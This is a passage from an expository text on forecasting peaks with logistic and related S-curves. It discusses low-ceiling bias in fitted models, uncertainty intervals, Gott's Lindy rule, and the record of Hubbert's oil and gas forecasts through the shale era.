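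Newer simulations also put the turning point for the ceiling near the peak. Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, generated daily case counts from a generalised logistic curve,

dN/dt = r N^p (1 - N/K)

with r = 0.16, p = 0.98 and K = 20,000. They fitted the same model to the first 20 days, the first 30 days, and so on up to 90, with 500 artificial series for each of three levels of noise. As a measure of uncertainty, they compared the upper and lower ends of each 95% interval.

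Before the epidemic peaked, the intervals for r and p had upper ends less than 26% above their lower ends. The upper end of the interval for the ceiling was more than ten times the lower end until the data covered about 50 to 60 days, which was near or beyond the peak. In the noisier series, this interval sometimes widened as growth began to slow, and it narrowed sharply only when the data included days after the peak. These conditions were favourable, because the fitted model was the one that had generated the data.

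Narrow intervals could also miss the true value more often than they should. Karami and colleagues repeated the exercise with several epidemic models, for a total of 135 combinations of model, noise level and parameter. With the longest series, the typical interval was narrow in 104 of them, but in 27 of those, the 95% intervals contained the true value in fewer than 90% of the runs.

They also fitted the generalised logistic curve to 20, 30, 40, 50 and 63 days of data from the 1918 influenza epidemic in San Francisco. They restricted the ceiling to between 28,310 and 30,000 cases, a range based on the size of the whole epidemic. This is reasonable for studying how well the data determine r and p, but a forecaster on day 20 would not have known the epidemic's final size.

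In the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, estimates of the ceiling settled a week after the peak. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted Richards curves to the second wave, in which new cases peaked on 24 May. Data up to 25 May gave a ceiling of 223 cases. Data up to 29 May gave 271, and from 31 May the estimates stayed between 248 and 253. The interval for the 25 May estimate was 200 to 247, just below that range. According to the paper, this peak could have been detected seven days after it occurred.

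### Why fitted ceilings tend to be too low

Logistic curves fitted to unfinished growth often put the ceiling too low and the midpoint too near the present. This tendency is called low-ceiling bias.

Sandberg and colleagues simulated a contagion in which individual agents infect one another, and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to the cumulative cases as the outbreak progressed. The estimated midpoint stayed close to the date of each forecast and moved forward with it until the true midpoint, at about time 20. The fits began to identify the curve only around then. A forecaster relying on them would have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak before one was due.

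If a logistic fit puts the midpoint at the present, it also puts the ceiling at twice the current total. Sandberg and colleagues noticed that early estimates of the ceiling tend towards this value. In year 8 of the running example, such a fit would put the ceiling at 620 instead of 1,000, and the peak two years too early.

Modis regards the bias as a general property of fitting programs. In his experience, the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure's constraints allow, and noisy data let it flatten even earlier and lower. Even with weights chosen to raise the ceiling, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years. He replied to critics that this was within the expected error, which is fair for a single forecast, although the error was in the direction he had warned about.

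The three-reading calculation doesn't produce this bias by itself. Errors in the readings are as likely to raise the ceiling as to lower it, and the overestimates are larger. The bias may arise partly because forecasters discard some fits. In the example with readings in years 0, 2 and 4, a last value 5% too low gives a ceiling of 332, while one 5% too high gives no ceiling. A forecaster who discards the second result as a failed fit will report only ceilings that are too low. Many programs require an upper limit on the ceiling, which has a similar effect.

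*Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, by Van Den Bulte and Lilien, is the most thorough study of the bias. It examines the Bass curve, a model of product sales in which p measures outside influence and q measures imitation. The study started from three patterns in published fits: the estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had already bought, the estimate of q tended to fall as researchers added later data, and higher ceiling estimates went with lower estimates of q.

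One study refitted the curve for twelve innovations as more data came in. On average, a 10% increase in the number of buyers so far came with a 5% higher estimated ceiling, a 10% lower q and a 15% higher p. At that rate, the estimated ceiling rises by about 43% each time the number of buyers doubles. These steady shifts imply that the early estimates were biased, since more data would make unbiased estimates more precise without moving them steadily in one direction.

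A growing population, falling prices or differences between earlier and later buyers could produce this drift without any fault in the fitting. So Van den Bulte and Lilien also simulated sales from an exact Bass curve with random noise, and the estimates drifted by about the same amounts. In conditions typical of marketing data, the fitted ceiling and p could each be 20% too low, and q could be 30% too high. The bias was larger when the data were noisier, there were fewer observations, or the last observation was further below the ceiling.

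They trace the bias in nonlinear least squares, the method they studied, to ill-conditioning. The data contain too little information for the number of parameters, so very different combinations of p, q and K fit almost equally well, as in the trench that Sandberg and colleagues mapped.

The estimated peak date may be more accurate than the estimated ceiling. For a product with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, the largest of these errors would give estimates of p = 0.024 and q = 0.494. If they occurred together, the fitted curve would peak 5.8 years after launch instead of 6.2, with peak sales only about 2% too low. The fit would miss a fifth of the market, mostly in sales after the peak. A company using it would be roughly right about when to have its factories ready, but would expect sales to fall too soon.

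Fitting errors alone can also produce a link between low ceilings and fast growth. In the three-reading example, two fits to the same curve differed only because of errors. The fit with a ceiling of 3,141 had an r of 0.375, and the one with a ceiling of 626 had an r of 0.425. Modis notes the same pattern in his book, where slower growth goes with a larger niche. A researcher would have to show that such a correlation is stronger than the one fitting errors produce before treating it as a fact about markets or nature.

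The estimated ceiling can also drift downwards as data are added. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the direction depends on how the shape of the sales curve differs from a Bass curve. They attribute this difference to how much people vary in their readiness to buy. If the data are skewed more to the left than a Bass curve, with a longer build-up before the peak, later observations raise the estimates of the ceiling and p and lower q, as Van den Bulte and Lilien had found. If the data are skewed more to the right, with a longer tail of late sales, later observations lower the estimates of the ceiling and p and raise q, so an early Bass fit can put the ceiling too high.

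A more flexible curve can represent either kind of skew, but its estimates can also drift more. Bemmaor and Lee tested one that includes the Bass curve as a special case. Its estimates sometimes drifted substantially more than the Bass curve's, even on data generated from the flexible curve itself. On real sales data, it forecast more accurately than the Bass curve one period ahead, but its accuracy declined faster two and three periods ahead. Van den Bulte and Lilien had earlier found, in six innovations, that adding parameters to correct a possible misfit increased the drift.

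## Turning the fitted slope into a peak forecast

The slope of a logistic curve peaks at the midpoint t0, so forecasting the peak means estimating t0. The estimate's reliability depends on whether the forecaster knows the ceiling independently of the fit and whether the slope has already started to fall.

### When the ceiling comes from outside

A count of households, a geological survey or a physical limit may supply the ceiling K. The data then only have to supply the growth constant r and the current total N, which even early data determine fairly well. Rearranging the logarithmic form of the logistic solution gives the date of the peak:

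t0 = t + ln(K/N - 1)/r

Here t is the date when the total is N. The logarithm is positive if N is below half the ceiling, so the peak lies ahead, and negative if N is above half. When the total is a third of the ceiling, K/N - 1 equals 2 and the peak comes ln(2)/r after t.

In year 8 of the running example (K = 1,000, r = 0.4, t0 = 10), the total is 310. The formula then gives these forecasts:

| Assumed ceiling | Forecast peak | Additions per year at the peak |
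|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | year 10.0 | 100 |
| 2,000 | year 12.2 | 200 |
| 4,000 | year 14.2 | 400 |

Doubling the ceiling delays the peak by only about two years. While K is much larger than N, the "- 1" in the formula has little effect, so doubling K adds about ln(2) to the logarithm and about ln(2)/r to the date. That is the doubling time of early growth, or 1.7 years here. The delay is longer for later forecasts, rising from 1.8 years for one made in year 2 to 2.2 years in year 8, and it reaches ln(3)/r, or 2.7 years, once the total is half the lower ceiling.

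A rough estimate of the ceiling K can therefore still give a fair date for the peak, but not a fair height, because the slope at the peak is rK/4, which doubles when K doubles. A manufacturer who assumed a ceiling of 2,000 instead of 1,000 would expect the peak two years too late but build twice the capacity it needed.

In 1956, Hubbert forecast the American oil peak using two ceilings on total production. Bartlett (2000), in *An Analysis of U.S. and World Oil Production Patterns Using Hubbert-Style Curves*, did the same for the world with three. He fitted a Gaussian bell, which is close to a Hubbert curve, to production up to 1995. Ceilings of two, three and four trillion barrels put the peak in 2004, 2019 and 2030. Between two and three trillion, each extra billion barrels delayed the forecast peak by about five and a half days.

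The 26-year delay from doubling the total is longer than the roughly 21 years given by the formula, ln(3)/r, at the 5.3% a year that Deffeyes found for world oil. This is because Bartlett refitted the width of the bell for every total, and larger totals came with wider bells. For the same reason, output at the peak rose by only about half when the total doubled.

In *Global Oil Depletion* (UK Energy Research Centre, 2009), Sorrell, Speirs and colleagues varied both the total amount of oil and the shape of the production curve. Their estimates of the world's conventional oil ranged from 2,000 to 4,300 billion barrels, yet the peak dates fell between 2009 and 2031. They judged that a forecaster who assumes a given total can date the peak to within about a decade, provided nothing seriously disrupts the oil market.

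The formula depends on a ceiling estimated independently of the fitted curve. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a COVID-19 study whose rule of thumb was that logistic forecasts become reliable once the total passes a third of the ceiling. The study took its ceilings from the fits, and many were far too low, so countries seemed to have passed a third when they had not. Sandberg and colleagues would consider trusting such a rule only where independent evidence establishes the ceiling.

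### When the peak has passed

Once the slope has clearly turned down, the fit estimates when the peak occurred and forecasts the decline. In year 12 of the noisy version of the example, the Hubbert line gave a midpoint of year 9.96 and a ceiling of 995 units, so about 300 units remained.

The forecaster must first be sure that the slope has turned. Additions in years 9 to 12 were 94, 95, 102 and 88. If each figure has an error of about three units, the difference between two of them has a typical error of about four, so the drop of 14 in the last year is very probably real. If each error were ten units, the typical error in the difference would be about 14, and the drop could easily be noise. Delay in recognising a peak is a familiar problem in epidemics, where the decision to relax restrictions may depend on knowing that the peak has passed.

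### When neither is true

If growth is still speeding up and nothing outside the data limits the ceiling, the fitted date is at best a lower bound. Low-ceiling bias pulls the fitted midpoint towards the present, so the true peak will usually come later. As Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge, this bound isn't very useful. A forecaster learns that the peak may still be ahead, but not whether it is two or twenty years away.

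The actual peak can come before even the lower bound. Errors in the latest readings can make growth look less damped than it is, so the fitted peak comes too late or never. An outside shock, such as a lockdown or a collapse in demand, can also cause an earlier peak.

The shape of the damping also affects the estimated ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues recommend reading the fitted ceiling as an upper bound if damping grows quickly as soon as growth begins, but in that case it appears to be a lower bound. For example, damping grows quickly at first on a Richards curve with a = 0.4. A straight line continuing the growth rate from 10% of the true ceiling reaches zero at only 48% of that ceiling, so the estimate is far too low.

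A fit puts the ceiling too high when damping starts late and then strengthens. On a Richards curve with a = 2, the same calculation at 25% of the ceiling gives a ceiling 2.1 times the true value. It forecasts a peak 1.9/r away, when the real one is 1.0/r away. If a forecaster expects growth to run freely until it suddenly hits a limit, the peak may therefore come earlier than the fitted date.

### Attaching an error to the date

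Suppose the ceiling and the growth constant come from separate sources. Small errors then shift the peak date as follows:

- An error of δK in the ceiling shifts it by δK/(r(K - N)).
- An error of δr in the growth constant shifts it by -(t0 - t)δr/r.
- An error of δN in the current total shifts it by -δN divided by the current slope.

In year 8 of the example, an error of 100 in the ceiling shifts the peak by 0.36 years, an error of 0.02 in r shifts it by 0.1 years, and an error of three units in the total shifts it by less than two weeks. If the errors are independent, the combined shift is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, or about 0.4 years.

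The errors in a fitted curve's total, peak date and width are linked, so testing each one separately makes the fit look far more certain than it is. In Bartlett's fit to American oil, the best curve had an ultimate total of 222 billion barrels and a peak in mid-1975. Raising the total to 240 billion while holding the date and width fixed increased the typical gap between curve and data by 70%. When Bartlett let the date and width adjust, with the total still at 240 billion, the gap grew by only 15% and the peak moved to mid-1977.

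Refitting the other parameters for each ceiling produces a profile of the fit. The table shows this profile for the noisy example in year 8, using the starting total and the eight yearly additions, all with errors of three units.

| Ceiling | Best r | Peak date | Additions per year at the peak | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.43 | year 9.1 | 86 | 102 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | year 10.0 | 100 | 69 |
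| 1,500 | 0.38 | year 11.6 | 141 | 61 |
| 2,000 | 0.36 | year 12.7 | 180 | 68 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | year 16.1 | 420 | 92 |
| None | 0.32 | never | | 117 |

A 95% interval includes every ceiling whose sum of squared errors is within 3.84 error variances of the minimum. The variance here is 9, so the limit is about 61 + 35 = 96. Ceilings from a little over 800 to roughly 6,000 are within this limit. The forecast in year 8 is therefore that additions will peak between about year 9 and year 17, at between 90 and 500 a year.

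The interval extends much further above the best estimate than below it. Bartlett found the same for world oil production, which had not yet begun to fall. His best fit had a total of only 1.1 trillion barrels, most of which had already been extracted by 1995. Smaller totals fitted much worse, but larger ones fitted only slightly worse.

A bootstrap gives a similar interval by simulation. The forecaster generates perhaps a thousand artificial series from the fitted curve, with noise like that in the residuals, refits the curve to each, and records the peak date and height together. The middle 95% of the dates form the interval. The forecaster keeps each ceiling with its own date, because drawing them separately would produce combinations that no fit supports, such as a ceiling of 6,000 with a peak in year 9. Fits with no ceiling should count as "no peak in sight", because dropping them would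 add to the low-ceiling bias.

Modis points out that forecasters often leave out the confidence level. An error of ±10% usually refers to 68% confidence, so the true value will fall outside that range about three times in ten. The formula converts an error in the ceiling, such as the ±20% in his rule of thumb, into an error in the date. If the data reach half of the fitted ceiling and the true ceiling is up to 20% lower or higher, the peak may come up to 0.51/r earlier or 0.34/r later than the fitted date. In the running example, that is up to 1.3 years earlier or 0.8 years later. For American oil, where r is 0.055, it is up to nine years earlier or six years later.

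All these intervals assume that the curve is logistic, so they leave out the gap between a logistic and a Gompertz fit.

### The flat top

Near its peak, the slope of a logistic curve changes very little. As a fraction of its maximum it is

4 / (exp(x/2) + exp(-x/2))², where x = r(t - t0)

The slope stays within 1% of its maximum for 0.20/r on either side of the peak, and within 5% for 0.45/r. In the running example, the 5% range extends 1.1 years each way. American oil output should stay within 5% of its maximum for over sixteen years, more than eight on each side of the peak.

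Small fluctuations can therefore decide which year sets the record. In Oil & Gas Journal, Deffeyes put the fitted American peak in 1975, but output was highest in 1970, during what he called a "small blip" above the line. On his curve, the slope in 1970 was 98% of its maximum, so output only had to be about 2% above the curve to set a record. Bartlett's curve typically missed the yearly figures by 3.2% of peak output, so a deviation of about 2% was not unusual.

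Scoring a forecast by the record year alone is misleading, because a good fit can miss that year by five years and a bad fit can hit it by luck. Comparing a forecast window with a smoothed series is a fairer test. The curve's flat top also delays recognition of the peak, since three years after it, output on Deffeyes's curve would have fallen by less than 1%.

### The decline need not mirror the rise

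A logistic forecast assumes that the decline will mirror the rise. Nothing in the data before the peak supports this assumption. Sandberg and colleagues drew a set of curves with the same rise, midpoint and ceiling but different damping after the midpoint, and the curves approached the ceiling at very different speeds. Doubling the total at the peak to get the ceiling is therefore a guess unless the forecaster has independent grounds for expecting symmetry.

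In oil, declines have usually been slower than rises. Sorrell and colleagues found that most regions peaked well before they had produced half of their recoverable oil. If a region peaks at 40%, doubling its cumulative output at the peak gives a ceiling that is 20% too low. *Peak Oil*, a theoretical study of Hubbert's curve, reports a statistical comparison of many regions by Brandt (2007), in which the rate of increase exceeded the rate of decrease by a median of 0.05 a year. This difference matters for a forecast, although the study calls it slight. Output that rose by 8% a year would fall by only 3% a year after the peak, and would take 23 years to halve instead of nine.

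The United States, the standard example of a Hubbert curve, fits this pattern. Resilience's *The US crude production peak is not symmetrical* shows that both production and reserves fell more slowly than they had risen, and suggests that higher prices since the 1970s were a cause. Declines may become steeper, because Sorrell and colleagues found that decline rates were rising as production moved to smaller and offshore fields and as new methods drained fields faster.

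Oil & Gas Journal's *World oil supply* argues instead that many countries have several production peaks, almost all of them symmetrical in their upper parts, and that at most four such cycles can model nearly every country. But any smooth peak is approximately a parabola close to its top, so symmetry there is little evidence of how the long decline will look. A sum of several symmetrical bell curves can also reproduce a lopsided production history, much as Rządkowski's three waves reproduced a Gompertz curve.

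### What outside knowledge can add

An upper limit on the ceiling is often easier to find than the ceiling itself. An epidemic can't infect more people than the population contains, and a durable product can't have more first-time buyers than there are households. This limit sets the latest date for a logistic peak. If the ceiling in the example could not exceed 5,000, the peak would come no later than year 14.8. Additions were still rising in year 8, so the peak would fall within a window of about seven years.

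Theory may narrow the range of possible ceilings. In a simple epidemic model, herd immunity is reached once a share 1 - 1/R0 of the population has been infected, where R0 is the number of people each case infects at the start. Sandberg and colleagues suggest using this share to estimate the ceiling, but warn that early estimates of R0 are highly uncertain and that real populations do not mix at random. An R0 of 1.5 puts the ceiling at a third of the population, and an R0 of 3 puts it at two thirds. If the early growth rate is already known, this twofold range shifts the forecast peak by only about one doubling time, so the forecast is still useful. The actual total can exceed the herd-immunity level because people already infected at that point go on infecting others.

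Sandberg and colleagues also tested whether knowing r improves the estimates. They sampled a logistic curve with K = 1, r = 1 and t0 = 0 at five equally spaced times from -5 to -1, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and estimated the parameters by Bayesian fitting. Over 500 trials, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when r was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. They concluded that knowing the dynamics gives better estimates.

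The experiment is weaker support than these averages suggest. The estimates had a larger spread when r was known, 0.19 against 0.14. If those figures describe the variation between trials, the typical error of a single forecast is 0.19 with r known and 0.18 with r unknown. So knowing r removed most of the bias but did not make individual forecasts more accurate. The prior for the ceiling was also uniform from 0 to 2, so its mean was the true value, 1. The noise was larger than the first three readings on the curve, and data that noisy leave the estimate close to the prior. A prior centred on the wrong value would make a stronger test.

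A forecaster can also base a prior on similar cases, such as the ceilings reached by earlier products or diseases. Bewley and Griffiths' compact-disc forecasts suggest that this can help. The choice of cases is a weak point, though, because completed S-curves are the easiest to find, and forecasters tend to leave out products that failed early and trends that are still growing.

Without such knowledge, Modis's reweighting at least counteracts the known bias, but it adds no information. The more sets of weights a forecaster tries, the higher the highest ceiling will be, and the forecaster has to judge when to stop. Modis's forecast of Nobel laureates still came out too low, but it is only one case, so it doesn't show whether the adjustment is usually too small or too large.

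### Expecting a trend to last as long again

A different approach ignores the shape of the curve and uses only the age of the trend. The simplest version is to expect an unexplained trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought of the rule in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. If his visit came at a random moment in the Wall's existence, there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half. In that case, the Wall would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years, between a third and three times its present age. It came down 20 years later. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) gives the 95% version, in which the future lasts between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. In general, the chance of lasting at least Y times the present age again is 1/(1 + Y). For Y = 1 this is one half, so the median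 remaining time equals the present age.

The idea that something will last about as long again as it already has is also known as the Lindy effect. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that it has incompatible versions. If the median remaining life always equals the present age, the chance of reaching three times that age is one third, and the mean remaining life is infinite. If the mean remaining life always equals the present age, the chance of survival falls faster and the median remaining life is shorter than the present age.

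Ord also explains how such a rule could arise. Suppose something has a constant chance of ending each year, but nobody knows how large that chance is. Each year it survives is evidence that the chance is small, so its expected remaining life grows even though the chance itself hasn't changed. The effect still holds if the risk rises as a power of time, but not if it rises exponentially, as the risk of death does in later human life.

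The rule's 95% intervals have a good record. According to Ord, 44 New York plays were running on the day Gott published in 1993, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within their intervals. The intervals also held for about 94% of 313 world leaders. But the upper end of each interval is 1,521 times the lower end, so an interval can be correct and still be too wide to be useful.

The physicist Carlton Caves objects to applying Gott's rule where better information exists. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) gives the example of a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday, who by the rule has a one-in-three chance of living beyond 150. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, identifies the error. In a sample chosen without regard to age, half the members are in the first half of their lives, but this doesn't mean that each member has an even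 chance of doubling its age. Once the age is known, the forecaster should start from prior beliefs about total lifetimes and rule out lifetimes shorter than the present age. The result matches Gott's rule only if the prior contains no time scale.

Caves listed the 24 dogs owned by people in his department and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six oldest that it would not live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets. Gott replied that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition, and that his 95% intervals would hold for nearly all 24. Both are right about the dogs, but by defending his intervals only across the whole sample, Gott concedes the point that matters to a forecaster, who usually wants to predict one trend of known age.

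Gott accepts that better data give narrower forecasts. In May 1993, Gott's rule predicted that Bill Clinton would remain in office for another 3 to 4,953 days. Adding the constitutional limits and the record of earlier presidents narrowed the range to 226 to 2,796 days, and Clinton left after 2,795. Ord similarly argues that estimating everyone's remaining life as equal to their age would be too high as often as too low, but usually far off.

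*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* lists the questions of how to define the thing whose age counts and how often to update the forecast. Growth trends add another difficulty because a logistic curve has no starting date, so the age depends on when someone begins to count. In year 8 of the example, counting from year 0 gives a median peak date of year 16. Counting from when the total was one unit, more than seven years before year 0, gives year 23. The true peak is in year 10, when the count from year 0 still puts it ten years away.

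The rule also gives different answers when applied to time and to amount. Ord notes that it could apply to a quantity, such as the number of people who have bought an album. In year 8 the median ceiling would be twice the current total, or 620, and on a logistic curve the peak would be in year 8. Sandberg and colleagues think the version for time has some use if the start is known, but warn against the version for amount. An S-curve is near zero or near its ceiling most of the time, so a randomly timed observer is least likely to find it halfway up.

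Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* defends a limited use of the rule and applies it to progress in AI. It recommends modelling the process behind a trend where possible and using the rule only in true ignorance, as a default for people who assert that growth is about to stop without saying why. Caves sets a similar condition. A forecaster who knows of any limit on the ceiling doesn't meet it. If the ceiling in the example can't exceed 5,000, a logistic peak after year 14.8 is impossible, but the rule, counting from year 0, still gives it a 54% chance.

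## The record in oil, gas and coal

The best-known forecast of a peak is M. King Hubbert's for American oil. In March 1956 Hubbert, then a senior geologist at a Shell research company, told a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute that the country's output would peak around 1965, or around 1970 if there was much more oil than he thought. Output did peak in 1970. Hubbert did not fit a logistic curve in 1956, though many later writers credit his success to one fitted to past production.

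### The forecasts of 1956

In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) relied on two facts about any finite resource. Yearly output starts at zero and must eventually return to zero, and the area under its graph equals the total ever extracted. With an estimate of that total, he could work out how many squares of graph paper the curve should enclose and draw it by hand.

Hubbert's American total came mostly from other people's estimates. Lewis Weeks of Standard Oil of New Jersey had put the oil under the land area at 110 billion barrels. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion because recent production suggested it was too low, and added 20 billion for offshore fields based on government estimates. As a check, he took Wallace Pratt's figure of 170 billion barrels for all liquid hydrocarbons, subtracted the liquids that come from natural gas, and got 144 billion.

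Each rectangle on Hubbert's graph represented 25 billion barrels, so a total of 150 billion filled six. Past production already took up a little over two. Output was still rising, so the remaining area had to cover the rest of the rise and a long decline. Hubbert found it almost impossible to draw a curve that peaked much earlier or later than 1965. He then raised the total to 200 billion barrels, and the peak moved only to about 1970, even though the increase equaled eight East Texas oil fields. Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* (2011) attributes both totals to Pratt and Weeks, but the 200 billion was Hubbert's own allowance for error.

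He drew similar curves for other fuels:

| Fuel | Assumed total | Yearly output at the peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crude oil | 150 billion barrels | over 2.4 billion barrels | about 1965 |
| US crude oil, higher total | 200 billion barrels | 3 billion barrels | about 1970 |
| US natural gas | 850 trillion cubic feet | 14 trillion cubic feet | about 1970 |
| World crude oil | 1,250 billion barrels | 12.5 billion barrels | about 2000 |
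| World coal | 2,600 billion tonnes | about 6 billion tonnes | about 2150 |

Hubbert's curve for American oil had so little area left to fill that the estimated total production nearly determined the peak date. His world dates depended much more on how high he assumed the peak would be. He assumed that coal output would triple, but at the 1956 rate the same coal would have lasted about 1,250 years.

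### The later logistic fit

In *Hubbert's graphical-heuristic method (1956)*, published in Oil & Gas Journal, Richard Duncan pointed out that Hubbert's American curve is not symmetrical about its 1970 peak, so it can't be the slope of a logistic curve. Hubbert's numbers support this. A symmetrical curve totalling 200 billion barrels peaks once 100 billion have been extracted. The United States had extracted 52.5 billion by the start of 1956. With output rising from 2.4 to 3 billion barrels a year, the next 47.5 billion would have taken about 17 years, so the peak would have come in about 1973.

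Hubbert fitted a logistic curve to American production in a 1962 report. According to Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, he formally based his production curves on the logistic equation only in 1982. His 1956 curves are often mistakenly described as logistic, even in *A critique of Hubbert’s model for peak oil*, a mathematical study of where the method fails.

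In *Hubbert's model* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005), the physicist Alfred Cavallo reconstructed Hubbert's 1962 fit. Hubbert plotted output from 1911 to 1961 and chose a curve by eye, with a ceiling of 170 billion barrels and a growth constant of about 0.069 a year. (The article prints 0.687, which would put the peak in 1916.) This curve peaks in late 1966 or early 1967. Hubbert allowed for a ceiling of up to 225 billion barrels, so he expected the peak between 1967 and 1973.

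A computer fit to the same data does worse. Of the ceilings Cavallo tried, the lowest, 150 billion barrels, fit the data best and put the peak in 1964, only two years after Hubbert's report. A bias toward low ceilings would produce this result. A 1964 peak was also implausible at the time, because producers were deliberately idling wells that could have raised output by half.

Hubbert had better grounds than the logistic fit for his ceiling of 170 billion barrels. He reviewed 14 independent estimates of American oil from the preceding five years. Seven were between 145 and 200 billion barrels, in line with his own figure, three were between 200 and 300 billion, and four were between 300 and 600 billion. His successful forecast of the 1970 peak is therefore evidence that an outside estimate of the ceiling can give a useful peak date, but almost no evidence that a logistic fit can find the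 ceiling by itself.

Resilience's *A summary of Adam Brandt’s “Review of Mathematical Models of Future Oil Supply”* notes that other forecasters of the 1950s also came close to the right date, using different methods. All of them underestimated the total, some by a wide margin. Hubbert's own 1970 date came from his higher estimate of the total, which he thought unlikely.

### The American peak and the shale revival

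The United States produced 3.5 billion barrels of oil in 1970, about a sixth more than the peak of Hubbert's higher curve. Output then fell, recovered to a lower second peak in 1986 as oil arrived from northern Alaska, and fell again to 1.8 billion barrels in 2008. A forecast of long decline after 1970 was therefore broadly right for 38 years.

Then companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks dense rock so that the oil in it can flow. Output rose to 4.0 billion barrels in 2018, passing the 1970 record. In 2025 it averaged 13.7 million barrels a day, or about 5.0 billion over the year, according to *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026), from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). The EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts 13.9 million barrels a day for 2026 and 14.3 million for 2027.

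By the end of 2021 the country had extracted 239 billion barrels, 39 billion more than Hubbert's higher total. Deming, who calls the forecasts grossly in error, calculates that output in 2019 was more than six times the higher curve's forecast for that year and more than 13 times the lower curve's.

That criticism is too harsh about the peak. In 1956, the curve gave a good estimate of when domestic oil output would stop growing, 14 years ahead. The criticism is right that the curve was a bad guide to the total amount of oil left and to the distant future, and the correct peak date made later forecasters too confident in the rest of the curve.

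The gas forecast had a similar history. American gas output peaked in the early 1970s, soon after oil and close to Hubbert's date, but the peak was temporary. The second part of Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert's model* (2005) attributes it to price controls rather than a shrinking resource. Federal regulators had held the price of gas sold between states so low that in the 1960s a unit of energy from gas cost less than a third as much as one from oil. Producers therefore had little reason to look for more gas, and most of what they sold was extracted along with oil. Prices at the well rose nearly sixfold between 1973 and 1983, and production eventually stabilised. In 2025 the country produced a record 39 trillion cubic feet, according to EIA, almost three times the peak rate Hubbert forecast.

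### The world peak that kept moving

Hubbert's 1956 forecast for the world failed much sooner. Yearly output passed his peak rate of 12.5 billion barrels in 1966, and the running total passed his ceiling of 1,250 billion in 2011, according to *A critique of Hubbert's model*. By 2016 yearly output was nearly three times his peak rate. The paper's data include liquids from natural gas, which Hubbert left out, but these add far too little to explain the gap.

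In 1969 Hubbert revised the ceiling to between 1,350 and 2,100 billion barrels. The higher figure again gave a peak in 2000, now at 103 million barrels a day. This time he expected too much growth. The world produced only about 80 million barrels a day in 2004, and consumption did not reach 103 million until 2025.

The oil shocks of the 1970s explain much of the delay. World oil consumption grew by 7.8% a year before 1973, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Growth then slowed to 2.2%, and after the second shock in 1979 consumption fell and took ten years to recover. At the old pace, consumption would have reached its 2025 level by the mid-1980s. Slower growth makes a given amount of oil last longer, and a curve fitted before 1973 could not have predicted the slowdown.

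In 2002 Kenneth Deffeyes, a former colleague of Hubbert's at Shell, published a purer test of curve fitting in Oil & Gas Journal. He applied Hubbert linearisation to world production up to 2001, without an outside estimate of total recoverable oil. His fit put the midpoint in 2004 or 2005, so he predicted that output would peak then.

World crude output did not peak as forecast. Deming's *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* puts it at 34 billion barrels in 2018, or about 93 million a day. The paper also cites another forecast, made by Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère in 1998, of a peak shortly after 2000. Published estimates of the date eventually ranged from 2004 to 2047, according to *Peak Oil*.

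The method also failed with more data. *A critique of Hubbert's model* reports a logistic fit to the world's cumulative oil production up to 2016. The curve matched the data closely, with a typical error of 20 billion barrels, and gave a ceiling of 1,922 billion barrels and a peak in 2001. But output was still rising 15 years later, and the oil already extracted plus proven reserves came to 3,130 billion barrels, over 60% more than the fitted ceiling.

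World oil output has grown more linearly than exponentially since 1965, which helps explain this result. Annual output has risen by a fairly steady 0.33 billion barrels each year. With this kind of growth, as in the example of the mine with constant output, the ratio of annual to cumulative output falls even when there is no limit, so a logistic fit produces a ceiling anyway.

World oil output grew by 3.5% in 2025 to another record, as Dalrymple (2026) reports from the launch of the Energy Institute's review. That record may stand for some time, because war closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping in early 2026, and the EIA's October outlook assumes that flows from the Middle East will remain constrained for the rest of the year. A fall in output caused by the war would not show that a depletion forecast was right.

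### Tests across many regions

One correct date and several wrong ones don't show how often production follows a bell curve. Adam Brandt's 2007 study compared six curve shapes on 139 regions, ranging from American states to whole continents. No shape fit best everywhere and, as noted earlier, output usually rose faster than it fell. The study shows that a symmetrical bell is a poor default, but it fitted curves to past production, so it doesn't measure how well anyone could have forecast the peaks.

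*Petroleum resources pessimism debunked in Hubbert model and Hubbert modelers' assessment*, in Oil & Gas Journal, gives a much harsher count. Of 51 countries outside the exporters' cartel OPEC whose production Campbell had published, only eight appeared to follow a bell curve. A critic judged what counted as a bell, and countries that had not yet peaked could hardly show one, but the data came from Campbell, a leading advocate of the method.

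For forecasting, it matters more whether the estimated total stays stable as data accumulate. The UK Energy Research Centre fitted curves to discoveries in ten regions, and the estimates were mostly unstable. Sorrell and Speirs (2009), in *Methods of estimating ultimately recoverable resources*, concluded that curve fitting applies to fewer cases than its supporters claim, and that the uncertainty is wider than they usually assume. Because the curves were fitted to discoveries, this instability also undermines forecasts that use discovery to predict production.

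Hubbert himself expected production to follow the same curve as discovery some years later. In Deffeyes's version, the delay was about 11 years for the United States and 34 for the world. If this worked, a forecaster could date the production peak from a fall in discoveries, before production had slowed.

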